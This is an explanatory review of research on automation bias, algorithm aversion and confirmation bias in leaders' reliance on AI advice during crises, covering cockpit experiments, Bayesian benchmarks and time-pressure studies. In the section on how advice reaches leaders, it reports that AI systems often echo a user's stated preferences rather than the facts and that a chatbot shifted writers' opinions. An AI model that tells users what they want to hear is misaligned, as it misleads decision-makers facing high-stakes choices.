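# Automation bias and confirmation bias in leaders' trust of AI advice during crises

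## What automation bias, confirmation bias and crisis mean here

When a warning system reports an attack and a leader has ten minutes to decide what to do, the leader may respond to a false alarm or dismiss a real attack. Researchers have studied both mistakes since the early 1990s, mostly with pilots, students and doctors, and they now use the same terms for advice from AI.

The warning system in this example is a decision-support system, which is software that gives a person a recommendation, ranking or assessment and leaves the decision to that person. Other examples are a radar display that labels an aircraft hostile and a chatbot that a minister asks which option to take. Automation bias means relying on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) describe the two forms it usually takes. A commission error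 is acting on wrong advice, as when a leader retaliates against missiles that exist only on the display. An omission error is failing to act because the system gave no alert, as when a leader waits because the display is blank, even though a radar officer has phoned to report real missiles.

Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, is rejecting a system's advice even though it is at least as reliable as the alternative. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) note in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* that people are prone to it after they have seen a system make a mistake, even if the system does better than human judgement.

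Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, read and weigh evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. It applies to an ambassador's cable as much as to software. When the evidence is advice, the bias can lead to selective adherence, which means following advice that matches a prior belief or stereotype and discounting advice that does not. For example, a leader who thinks the adversary is bluffing might ask for a second reading of an alarm that a leader who has expected an attack for weeks would accept at once.

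It is hard to tell afterwards which bias was at work unless the advice and the leader's belief disagreed. If a leader expected an attack and believed a system's report of one, too much faith in the machine and too much faith in their own view would have led to the same act. The order of events also matters. In an advice-first procedure, people see the recommendation before they form their own answer, and in a judgement-first procedure they see it afterwards. When the advice comes first, it can become the belief that the person goes on to defend. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of recent experiments, describes physicians who saw a diagnosis and then looked for evidence to support it.

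### The cockpit experiments

The term "automation bias" comes from Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka's work on airline cockpits in the 1990s. Jovchevski and colleagues recount a 1992 study in which Mosier's group simulated an engine fire and gave some pilots an automated checklist with an incorrect instruction to shut down the healthy engine. Of those pilots, 75% shut it down, compared with 25% of pilots with a traditional checklist. In 1998 the group defined automation bias as the errors people make when they use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", which means relying on the cue instead of checking for themselves.

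People might, though, have missed the same things without any machine. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested this in *Does automation bias decision-making?* by running one simulated flight task with and without an automated aid. The study is old (the students used a 486 desktop computer), but its design is still a good guide to what a test of automation bias needs. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the full set-up of what is evidently the same experiment, since the 80 students and the error rates match.

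Each student flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and also had to press buttons whenever the aircraft passed a point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. There were 100 such events. Half the students also had a monitoring aid, a panel of messages that announced events and recommended an action. The experimenters warned them that the aid could miss events or be wrong, and told them that the gauges and the map were always accurate. The aid missed six events and gave a wrong directive on six others. Students could have caught all twelve errors by checking the gauges and the map.

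Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the six unannounced events (3%), while students with it missed 2.44 (41%). Students with the aid also obeyed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives (about 65%). Only one obeyed none, and nearly a quarter obeyed all six. The 65% has no comparison group because students without the aid received no directives. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reported Skitka's explanations that people choose the option that takes the least effort, slack off when they share a task with a computer much as they do with a colleague, and treat the computer as an authority.

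Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for students without it. Skitka and colleagues summarised the experiment as one in which people without the aid outperformed people with it, which is true of the events the aid missed but not of the whole session. An imperfect aid can raise the average and still cause new errors where it fails, and the higher average matters little to a leader if the one false directive is a missile alarm.

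Parasuraman and Manzey's later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), also concluded that imperfect decision aids produce both omission and commission errors. It found that complacency, a closely related lapse in monitoring when people juggle several tasks, affects experts as well as novices and persists despite simple practice.

### Counting good and bad reliance

The experimenters could count errors because they knew which messages were wrong. The same method works for any advice if the person's first answer is recorded. In an invented example, a leader makes many yes-or-no decisions, writing down a first answer to each before seeing a system's advice. The advice contradicts the first answer in 100 cases and is right in 70 of them. The leader switches in 40 of those 70 cases and in 15 of the 30 where the advice is wrong.

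| | Leader switches to the advice | Leader keeps the first answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advice is right (70 cases) | 40: good advice followed | 30: good advice rejected |
| Advice is wrong (30 cases) | 15: bad advice followed | 15: bad advice rejected |

The leader rejected 30 of 70 pieces of good advice (43%) and followed 15 of 30 pieces of bad advice (50%), so one person can show both algorithm aversion and automation bias. The switching rate, the share of decisions in which a person changes their first answer after seeing advice, is 55%. Since the system is right 70% of the time, that rate alone suggests the leader is slightly too sceptical, but it doesn't show how often the leader made each kind of error.

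The leader ends up with 55 right answers out of 100, 40 from switching to good advice and 15 from refusing bad advice. Always following the advice would have given 70. Switching at random 55% of the time would have given 52 on average, so the leader's judgment about when to trust the advice added three right answers. Calibrated reliance means following advice when it is likely to be right and rejecting it when it is likely to be wrong. It depends on following good advice more often than bad, and this leader followed 57% of the good advice and 50% of the bad, a gap of only seven percentage points.

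A high percentage in the bottom row does not by itself show bias. A leader who always followed the advice would follow 100% of the bad advice, but with nothing else to go on, that would be the best available policy, and it would be odd to call it a bias. Jovchevski and colleagues therefore call an error automation bias only if contradicting evidence was within reach, as the gauges were for Skitka's students. The bias is weak if the user never looks at that evidence, and strong if the user sees it and follows the machine anyway. They exclude errors that people make because they had no reasonable chance to check. That exclusion matters a good deal in a crisis. If the deadline left no time to call a second radar station, acting on a false alarm may reflect a bad procedure rather than a biased leader. So the 15 errors in the table count as automation bias only if the leader had something to check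 the advice against.

The table also leaves out cases in which the advice agrees with the first answer. Confirmation bias can cause harm in these cases, because agreement may make a leader more confident in a shared mistake without changing any answer. To detect selective adherence, an experimenter has to show equally good advice to people with different beliefs, or vary whether the advice fits one person's beliefs, and compare how often people accept it.

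### Trust and reliance

Romeo and Conti use a standard definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Questionnaires measure this attitude. Reliance is behaviour, such as switching to the AI's advice, obeying it or failing to check it, and it often doesn't match the trust people report.

Skitka's students thought the aid announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%, yet they still relied on it to detect events for them. In a 2021 experiment by Gaube and colleagues, which Romeo and Conti summarise, radiologists rated advice labelled as coming from an AI as lower in quality but relied on it anyway. According to Aviation Today, virtually all the pilots in a set of simulated flights shut down an engine in response to a false fire message, then answered on a questionnaire that such a message alone was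 not enough to diagnose a fire. Surveys that ask officials how far they trust AI are therefore weak evidence of how they would respond to an alarm.

### Crises, leaders and the two routes

A crisis is a situation with a serious threat, little time to decide and high uncertainty. A pension shortfall is not a crisis in this sense because, although it is serious and uncertain, it leaves years to decide. Kahn and colleagues write that time limits, workload and stress can either worsen or lessen automation bias, so it is still unclear how the pressure of a crisis affects reliance on AI advice.

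A leader is someone with the authority to commit a government, an armed force or a large organisation to a course of action. Presidents and ministers are leaders in this sense, and so is a warship captain who must decide whether to fire, as the captain of the USS Vincennes had to in 1988 before his crew shot down an Iranian airliner. An analyst who prepares a list of options is not a leader, even if the list determines the decision.

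AI advice can reach such a person directly, from a display or a chatbot. A display shows the same alarm to everyone watching, while a chatbot's answer depends on what the leader asks and how the leader words it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI systems often produce answers that reflect a user's stated preferences rather than the facts. A leader who types that an attack is surely coming may get agreement, and can then mistake it for an independent judgment.

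AI advice can also reach a leader through staff, as when an aide asks a chatbot a question and works the answer into a memo. The leader may not know that an AI was involved and may therefore judge only the aide. The memo may also omit anything the system failed to flag. The aide's own opinions may have shifted too. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which a chatbot that helped people write moved both the opinions in the text and the writers' own opinions towards those the model suggested.

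In a second experiment in Skitka's NASA report, 144 students did the flight task, 48 of them alone and the rest in crews of two. Having a second crew member made no significant difference to either kind of error. Neither telling students that they must verify every directive nor adding the word "Verify" to each message helped significantly. Explaining automation bias beforehand cut commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but did not reduce omission errors. A student co-pilot busy with multiplication problems is very different from a national security adviser, so the result shows only that adding a second person is not enough by itself to prevent these errors.

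### How common automation bias is

Nobody has a general rate for automation bias. Romeo and Conti gathered 35 experiments published between January 2015 and April 2025, with 19,774 participants. Eleven were in healthcare and five in national security. Some effects are very large. When 27 radiologists read mammograms with wrong AI suggestions, the accuracy of the least experienced fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of the most experienced from 82.3% to 45.5%.

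These figures are hard to combine because the experiments measured different things. The most common measure was agreement with wrong advice. Others counted how often people switched completely to the system's answer, or used the "weight of advice", which is how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the advice, as a fraction of the gap between the two. For example, if someone first expects 100 casualties, sees a forecast of 200 and settles on 130, the weight of advice is 0.3. Romeo and Conti also selected studies that set out to examine automation bias or over-reliance, so the proportion that found it does not measure how often it occurs in ordinary work.

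Three of the 35 studies found no automation bias. Their participants, who included police officers and mental health practitioners, tended to accept advice that fitted their prior judgement and to doubt advice that did not. Romeo and Conti object that these studies do not account for people who rely on wrong advice despite expressing reluctance, as Gaube's radiologists did. Their objection is a good reason to be cautious about stated attitudes, but it does not show that the police officers followed bad advice.

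Bengio and colleagues conclude that automation bias persists with new AI tools, and that evidence from tasks done with generative AI has accumulated since January 2025. They cite a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested annotations labelled as AI-generated. Participants were less likely to correct wrong annotations when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favourably. Greater accuracy can increase people's trust in a system and so reduce how much they check it, according to earlier review work that Romeo and Conti draw on.

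Unlike most of these participants, leaders have to answer for the outcome, and it is unclear how much that protects them. Bengio and colleagues say the size of the bias appears to depend partly on accountability, but Romeo and Conti found little support for accountability as a remedy. In an experiment on choosing job candidates, telling people that the system could be wrong made them check its recommendations more thoroughly, but stressing their responsibility did not.

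## Why time pressure and prior belief should change trust in advice

A deadline leaves a leader less time both to check a system's recommendation and to reconsider their own view. Pressure could therefore make a leader more likely to accept the recommendation or more likely to keep their original view. Psychologists have proposed several mechanisms for how people handle advice under pressure, and these imply different effects.

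### Saving effort

To verify a missile alarm, a leader has to phone a radar station, wait for an answer and weigh one report against another, while accepting the alarm takes no work. If people spend as little effort as they can, a shorter deadline should make them accept more advice unchecked, whether it is right or wrong. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), a review that focuses on healthcare, lists workload, task complexity and time constraint among the conditions that strain people's mental resources and so affect the bias.

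Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, also link automation bias to mental load. They found it even in people doing a single task, typically a diagnosis, when the advice was hard to verify. A leader facing one alarm is in a similar position. However, few of the studies they reviewed reported whether the bias was statistically significant against a control group. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports contrary evidence from an experiment. Participants acted on wrong alerts and missed errors that the software had not flagged, but harder tasks and interruptions did not increase either kind of error.

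*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,784 people checked annotations of emissions figures from company reports. Some participants had to enter the right figure after marking one as wrong. They corrected fewer wrong figures than the other participants, but also left more of the correct ones alone. The extra work made them more accepting of the annotations, but their overall accuracy was no worse (68%, against 66% for the others). Nobody faced a deadline, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about haste.

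When a leader already has a firm answer, the easiest course may be to keep it and ignore the display, so saving effort does not always lead to following the machine's advice.

### Holding to whatever came first

Anchoring is the tendency to rely too heavily on an initial suggestion. Suppose a system estimates that an adversary has 200 missiles ready. A minister who starts from that figure might work down to 120 after an hour with the intelligence reports, but only to 180 if the meeting ends in five minutes. If the minister had written down 60 before seeing the system's figure, the same deadline might leave the answer at 80. The deadline leaves the minister's answer closer to the system's estimate in the first case and further from it in the second, although the minister's opinion of the system is the same in both. Beck and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which anchoring grew stronger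 when people had less time.

Older research suggests that a first impression also affects how people interpret later information. *Hypotheses on Misperception* (Jervis, 1968), an article on how governments misread one another, describes an experiment with playing cards whose suits had the wrong colours. People took longer to recognise these cards than normal ones, and some at first mistook them for normal cards. Once they had partly confirmed a guess, almost nothing could change it. Jervis also cites a 1952 study in which people who judged someone early found later information harder to absorb than people who waited until they had seen all of it. Having leaders form a judgement before they see the AI's advice may therefore protect them from the machine's errors but lead them to defend their own.

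### Falling back on habit under threat

A threat may have effects separate from those of time pressure. Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981), in *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, argued that people whose vital interests are threatened attend to fewer sources of information, and that control moves to fewer people, higher up. Both changes push a person, group or organisation towards its best-learned response.

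How time pressure affects trust in AI advice depends on what the leader has practised. An air-defence crew that has drilled for years on following its display would fall back on the display. A president who has always consulted the same three people would fall back on them and on familiar beliefs about the adversary. A leader who consults fewer sources could leave out the AI, or the radar officer who would have contradicted it.

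Staw and colleagues expected only some threats to have this effect. They predicted that a group would unite and sideline dissenters if it blamed an outside enemy and expected to win. If it blamed its own failings or expected to lose, they predicted more dissent and weaker leadership. They also thought that falling back on an old response could be right when circumstances had changed only a little.

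They built the theory by reviewing other people's studies, and most of the evidence on individuals came from the 1940s and 1950s. More than forty years later, *Old Habits Die Hard* (DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues, 2025) found that researchers had used the theory widely but developed it little, and still needed to establish which threats produce rigidity and under what conditions. The theory is a plausible account of what a frightened cabinet might do, but it gives no estimate of how strong the effect would be.

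### High stakes and blame

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, describe research on algorithm aversion in which people became more cautious about trusting algorithms as the stakes rose. They also expected time limits to increase automation bias, but treated this as settled by earlier work and did not test it. A crisis combines high stakes with little time, so on this account the stakes would make a leader more cautious about AI advice, while the time pressure would make the leader more likely to over-rely on it.

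Fear of blame could also make a leader either less or more likely to follow AI advice. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) cites a study in which people judged professionals more harshly for seeking advice from an algorithm than from a human. A leader who expects an inquiry might reject a machine's advice for that reason. But *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, a PSQH article on patient safety, notes that people may shed responsibility for a task when an automated system is performing it too. A leader might follow the system because "the computer recommended it" would be a defence. I expect much depends on whether the leader's own procedures require a justification for overriding the system rather than for following it.

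### What a track record does to trust

A leader who has used a system before will have some view of how often it is right. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a system's errors at the end of a shift, when they have several tasks at once and the system has generally been reliable.

The mammogram experiment with 27 radiologists fits this pattern. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, explains that the researchers made the first 10 suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. The radiologists' accuracy fell sharply on those 12. But they all saw the 10 correct suggestions first, so the experiment does not show how much those suggestions contributed to the drop. Beck and colleagues varied the first three suggestions, making them either all right or all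 wrong, and found no effect on how people handled the next seven. Three examples may be too few to change anyone's opinion of AI.

Errors can have the opposite effect. Dietvorst and colleagues ran five experiments on what people do after seeing an algorithm fail. In one, 361 people played admissions officers and predicted how well real business students had done. Some first watched a statistical model make 15 predictions and learned the true result each time. Others made 15 predictions themselves, a third group did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's predictions or their own would determine their pay over ten more rounds.

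People who had seen the model's results chose it less often, including those who had seen it outperform them. On a five-point scale, average confidence in the model was 3.04 in the control group and 2.49 among people who had seen only the model's results. Seeing their own mistakes did not significantly reduce people's confidence in themselves. The pattern held in a task about airline passengers, where people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's.

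*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* offers the possible explanation that people expect automation to be flawless and so give its errors too much weight. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, point out that this influential evidence of aversion concerns people who have just seen an algorithm err, and that other studies of whether people prefer human advice have had mixed results. Dietvorst's participants also had at most a few dollars at stake and had to commit to either the model or their own judgment for all ten rounds, whereas a leader can weigh advice case by case.

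After a missile-warning system has been correctly silent on thousands of quiet days, a leader may learn to relax whenever the display is blank. If no attack has ever come, every alarm it has raised was false, and the same leader may also learn to doubt the next one.

### When trusting agreeable advice is reasonable

Leaders can have good reason to trust AI advice less after an error and more after it agrees with them, so these changes are not always signs of algorithm aversion or confirmation bias. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, provides a benchmark for how much trust should change in each case.

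Suppose a leader thinks a system is equally likely to be good, meaning right 90% of the time, or useless, meaning right 50% of the time. After one correct report, the probability that the system is good rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5), or 64%. After one wrong report, it falls instead to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5), or 17%. An error should therefore lower trust more than a success raises it. Dietvorst's participants still lost more trust than this would justify, since many bet on themselves after watching the model beat them.

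In a crisis, the leader has to act before learning whether the report was correct, and can judge it only against what they already believe. Suppose the leader is 80% sure an attack is coming. The table shows what would happen in 1,000 such situations if the system's quality were unrelated to whether an attack was coming.

| | System reports an attack | System reports no attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
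| Real attack, good system (400) | 360 | 40 |
| Real attack, useless system (400) | 200 | 200 |
| No attack, good system (100) | 10 | 90 |
| No attack, useless system (100) | 50 | 50 |
| Total (1,000) | 620 | 380 |

The system reports an attack in 620 of the 1,000 situations. The system is good in 370 of those, so the leader's trust in it should rise from 50% to about 60%. The attack is real in 560 of them, so the leader's belief in an attack should rise from 80% to about 90%. The system reports no attack in the other 380 situations. It is good in 130 of those, so trust should fall to about 34%. There is a real attack in 240 of them, so belief in an attack should fall to about 63%.

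The leader now trusts the system more if it agreed and less if it disagreed. This is reasonable, just as someone whose bathroom scale shows a loss of 20 kilos overnight is right to suspect the scale. But the calculation assumes that the 80% is correct. If that figure was only a hunch, the leader may be badly wrong even after updating correctly.

If a second leader thought an attack only 20% likely, the "no attack" report would raise that leader's trust in the system to about 60%. The two leaders would then disagree about how much to trust the system, but both would lower their estimate of an attack, the first from 80% to 63% and the second from 20% to 10%.

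In *Misperceptions About Perceptual Bias*, Gerber and Green (1999) apply the same reasoning to voters. In a well-known 1979 experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty each found more fault with a study that contradicted them. Gerber and Green argue that finding unwelcome evidence less credible can be consistent with Bayes' rule, and that most studies claiming to show biased learning cannot rule this out. Their test for bias is whether two people who start equally uncertain and consider a source equally credible beforehand respond equally to what it reports. In their model of bias, people shrink unwelcome evidence by some fraction before updating on it.

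For numerical estimates, their formula gives the right weight of advice:

weight = own variance / (own variance + advice variance)

Variance here measures how uncertain each estimate is. The weight of 0.3 in the casualty example is correct if the forecast's variance is about 2.3 times that of the person's own estimate, and too low if the two are equally uncertain.

In the missile example, a leader who reads "no attack" and stays 78% sure of an attack has discounted the report too heavily. Becoming more sure would be even stranger, unless the leader suspected that an enemy preparing to strike had tampered with the system.

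Counting the same evidence twice is also a mistake. Suppose staff enter the leader's own 80% estimate into a system as its starting assumption. If the sensor data favors neither conclusion, the system will report an 80% chance of attack, or odds of 4 to 1. A leader who mistakes this for an independent estimate will multiply the two sets of odds and get 16 to 1, or 94%, becoming much surer of an attack without any new evidence. Asking a chatbot a leading question carries the same risk.

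### How leaders fit evidence to belief

Jervis's article examines real decision-makers, drawing on diplomatic history as well as laboratory work. His first hypothesis is that they tend to fit incoming information into their existing theories, especially when the information is ambiguous or they are confident in the theory. He did not think this was necessarily irrational, because evidence about another state's intentions is nearly always ambiguous and may be deliberately deceptive. A government that revised its view with every cable could not keep a consistent policy.

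Jervis compares Winston Churchill with Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister who tried to appease Hitler. Churchill was right about the Nazis, but Jervis argues that he fitted ambiguous evidence to his own view much as Chamberlain did, rather than weighing each German move with an open mind. Likewise, a leader who overrides an AI system and turns out to be right may have reasoned no better than one who turns out to be wrong, and a few famous cases are not enough to show which of them handled the advice well.

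Jervis still believed that decision-makers more often hold on to an established view too long than give it up too easily. He also proposed that they can fit contradictory information into their existing view more easily when it arrives bit by bit, because they can explain away each piece. In the missile example, if the system sends a second "no attack" report based on fresh data, the four counts in the right-hand column become 4, 100, 81 and 25, and belief in an attack should fall to 104 out of 210, or about 50%. After a third report, it should be about 37%, and trust in the system should have recovered to 54%. A leader who dismisses each report separately instead goes back to 80% every time.

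Jervis recommended that decision-makers state in advance what evidence would count against their theories. He also warned that events often give a belief less independent support than they seem to, because people interpret those events in light of the belief. His hypotheses come from selected historical cases and experiments on other subjects, so they cannot show how often leaders discount evidence more than they should.

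### Predictions that experiments can separate

When people see the AI's advice before answering, effort saving and anchoring both predict that a tighter deadline will move their answers closer to the advice. When people answer first, anchoring predicts that they will switch to the AI's answer less often under time pressure. But effort saving predicts that they will switch more often, at least if they are unsure of their first answer, because adopting a ready-made answer is easier than working out which one is right. An experimenter can test these predictions by randomly assigning both the deadline and whether the advice comes first.

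Testing threat rigidity requires a threat that is separate from the deadline and participants with different habits. If half of them have practised with the system until using it is routine, a threat should make that half rely on it more, while the others should return to whatever they used before. To study blame, an experimenter could tell some participants that they will have to justify following the system and others that they will have to justify overriding it.

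The effect of prior belief is harder to measure because the switching rate can be misleading. The leader who went from 80% to 63% gave the report the weight it deserved but still expects an attack, so a yes-or-no question would record no change. Experimenters therefore need to ask people how sure they are of their answer, and how reliable they think the system is, before showing them any advice.

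Time pressure can also change how much reliance is justified. Suppose a leader's own judgement is right 80% of the time with an hour to think and 60% of the time with one minute, while the AI system is right 70% of the time. A leader who has to choose one or the other would do better to use their own judgement with an hour and the system with a minute. Deferring more under a deadline may therefore be sensible. To distinguish this from automation bias, an experimenter needs a comparison group that works to the same deadline without advice.

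## Experiments on time pressure and AI advice

Under a deadline, people could give more weight to an AI system's advice or more weight to what they already thought. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, put both possibilities into one formula by adding exponents to Bayes' rule:

final odds = (prior odds)^γ × (evidence ratio)^α × (advice ratio)^β

The advice ratio is the chance of getting this advice if a claim is true, divided by the chance of getting it if the claim is false. The evidence ratio is the same calculation for everything else the person can see. For an unbiased person, all three exponents equal 1. People who anchor on the AI's answer have a β above 1, and people with confirmation bias have a γ above 1.

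A leader who is 80% sure of a missile attack (odds of 4 to 1) reads a system's report of no attack. The leader thinks the system is as likely to be useless as good, and so puts the chance of that report at 30% if an attack is coming and 70% if it isn't. An unbiased leader would multiply 4 by 0.3/0.7 and be 63% sure of an attack. A leader with a β of 2 would be 42% sure. A leader with a γ of 2 would be 87% sure, up from 80% before the report.

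Nobody can observe these exponents directly, so Rastogi and colleagues measured how often people agreed with the AI in cases where they had reason to disagree. The rate of agreement rises with β.

### When the advice comes first

In the first experiment, 47 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, predicted whether students would pass or fail a class. They used ten facts about each student, such as absences and past failures. They practised on 15 students, seeing the right answer and the AI's prediction after each attempt, and the researchers told them that the AI was 85% accurate. They then judged 36 more students with the AI's prediction on the screen from the start. Everyone did blocks with 10, 15, 20 and 25 seconds per student, in random order, and nobody could move on early.

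For eight of the 36 students, the researchers reversed a correct AI prediction, showing participants an error they had probably learned enough to catch. Participants disagreed with 48% of these reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25 seconds. Each participant saw only two of them at each time limit, so each percentage is based on 94 answers. The estimated effect was one percentage point per extra second, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 1.8, so extra time may have helped a lot or hardly at all.

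For the other 28 students, people disagreed with the AI about 10% of the time, however long they had. The AI was wrong about seven of those students (25%), so people must have missed most of its errors even with 25 seconds. More time seems to help people reject bad advice only if they know something that contradicts it. Another ten minutes to consider a false alarm does little for a leader if nobody in the room has other data.

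Some of the agreement was also reasonable. The researchers deliberately overstated the AI's accuracy, and the predictions they showed in the test were right only 58% of the time. Someone who believes a system is right 85% of the time and has 10 seconds to decide should usually accept its predictions.

Rastogi and colleagues then ran a larger experiment, with 479 people, that included a group working without AI. Participants could see three facts about each student that the AI lacked. Some groups had 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 seconds when it was high. The table shows how well people did when the AI had low confidence and was wrong.

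| Group | Time per student | Correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 25 seconds | 61.8% |
| AI, with extra time when it was unsure | 25 seconds | 37.5% |
| The same, and people knew that it was unsure | 25 seconds | 43.8% |
| AI, with the same time for every student | 17.5 seconds | 36.4% |
| AI, with random times | 10 or 25 seconds | 36.2% |

With 25 seconds each, people who saw wrong AI advice did far worse than people who saw none, and barely better than people who had the same advice and less time. Extra time helped noticeably only when people knew that the AI was unsure. Knowing this might have helped even without extra time, but no group was tested that way.

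The short deadline did not increase agreement either. When the AI was confident, people with 10 seconds agreed with 84% of its predictions, while people who always had 17.5 seconds agreed with 88%. Rastogi and colleagues suspect that getting extra time only for the AI's doubtful predictions made people think the AI was worse than it was. Similarly, a headquarters that schedules long reviews only for doubtful alarms might teach its staff to distrust the good ones.

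### Specialists under a countdown

These participants had practised for a few minutes, whereas a leader's advisers may have decades of experience. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, they repeated the task with the same images and an AI's estimates to help them. In each session, they had a 10-second countdown for half the images.

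The researchers counted a case as automation bias only if an expert's unaided estimate was on the correct side of 25%, a threshold that matters for DNA sequencing, and the expert then followed the AI to the wrong side. This happened in 38 of 560 assessments (7%), 19 with the countdown and 19 without it. In another 29, a correct AI estimate moved an expert from the wrong side to the correct one.

The countdown increased the weight experts gave the AI's estimates. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the estimate) to 1 (adopting it), they averaged 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), a study of confirmation bias in pathology, reports a similar rise from 0.49 to 0.55. The number of assessments and the average confidence match, so it almost certainly analyzes the same experiment and is not independent confirmation.

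Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe but not more frequent. The experts' estimates were wrong by an average of 19.4 percentage points in the 19 cases without a countdown and 27.8 in the 19 cases with one. I would not put much weight on this difference, because the errors varied widely within each set and the researchers did not test it for significance. No group estimated the images twice without AI, so some experts whose estimates were close to 25% may have crossed that threshold by chance.

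Relying on the AI under the countdown may also have been sensible. When the experts worked alone, their estimates were off by an average of 13.6 points without the countdown and 15.3 with it. With the AI's help, their average error was 11.7 points without the countdown and 12.2 with it. The experts' own estimates got worse under time pressure while the AI's stayed the same, so the AI's estimates deserved somewhat more weight.

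### When people answer first

In a judgement-first procedure, a deadline can shorten the time people have to form an answer or to reconsider it. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, examined the two periods separately. People generally tended to keep their first answers, but they were more likely to follow the AI's suggestions when they had longer to make the final decision. The effect of having longer to study the problem first depended on the task.

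Cao and colleagues' result fits anchoring better than effort saving, because people trying to save effort would have switched to the AI's answer more often under a deadline. A president who has already told others in the room that an attack is real would be more likely to keep that view with two minutes to read an AI assessment casting doubt on it than with twenty. That could be good or bad, since the president may have been right.

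Rastogi's first experiment and Cao's study together suggest that time pressure makes people more likely to stick with whichever answer came first. Rastogi's participants saw the AI's answer first, and they agreed with its errors more often when they had less time. Cao's participants started with their own answers and changed them less often when they had less time. If this pattern holds generally, the order in which staff brief a leader matters most when time is shortest.

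In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2023) gave people logic puzzles and showed them the AI's answer either before or after they gave their own. When people answered first, their over-reliance on the AI rose marginally under time pressure. This fits the pattern less well, because over-reliance should have fallen if pressure strengthened people's own first answers.

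Swaroop and colleagues note that this result probably depends on how rushed people were in each phase, which they did not test separately. If a leader has ten minutes to respond to an alarm and spends two forming a view and eight studying the AI's assessment, the first view is likely to be weak and easy to abandon. A leader who instead spends eight minutes forming a view has little time left to study the assessment and change course. Time pressure may therefore lead people to keep their first answer only when they had enough time to form it. This would reconcile the two studies, though neither tested it.

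Leaders who are short of time have a practical reason to see the AI's advice first. Under time pressure, Swaroop's participants were significantly faster when they saw the AI's answer first, and in some circumstances they were as accurate as people who saw it later or not at all. A ship's captain with 90 seconds to identify an aircraft may not have time to make two separate judgements.

The best order may also depend on the task. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje and colleagues (2026) showed people AI advice either alongside a pair of faces or at a different time, and concluded that no single arrangement suits every use.

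### Advice on request

A leader with a chatbot can decide whether to ask it for advice. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied this situation and coined the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They used seven questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

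Participants could consult a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, on each question. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. GPT-4o is now an old model, but that matters little because the researchers controlled its answers.

In the first experiment, which had 359 participants, people without the chatbot answered 45.8% of the questions correctly. People with access to it answered 71.0% correctly when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They were also about 12 percentage points more confident than people without it, even though about half of its answers were wrong.

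The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'* reported that people accepted wrong AI answers 80% of the time. The figure is correct, but it covers only the questions on which people opened the chat. They opened it for about 53% of the questions on which the chatbot would have given a wrong answer, so they accepted its error on about 42% of all such questions.

The second experiment tested time pressure by limiting about half of its 485 participants to 30 seconds per question. All participants had access to the chatbot except on one question, which measured how well they did alone.

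| | No time limit | 30 seconds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opened the chat | 53.9% | 49.9% |
| Followed right advice after opening it | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Followed wrong advice after opening it | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Answered correctly without AI | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Regular users: correct when the AI was right | 80.0% | 71.3% |
| Regular users: correct when the AI was wrong | 20.4% | 12.1% |

People who opened the chat followed wrong advice about three quarters of the time, and the 30-second limit did not increase that rate. Shaw and Nave report that, under time pressure, the odds of a correct answer were about 14 times higher when the AI was right than when it was wrong. The deadline did not increase this ratio, which was 16 across all three of their experiments.

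The deadline may have made people worse at telling good advice from bad. Without the deadline, they followed correct advice 5.7 percentage points more often than wrong advice, but with it, they followed correct advice 4.9 points less often than wrong advice. This change was not statistically significant, and some of the drop may come from people who opened the chat and ran out of time.

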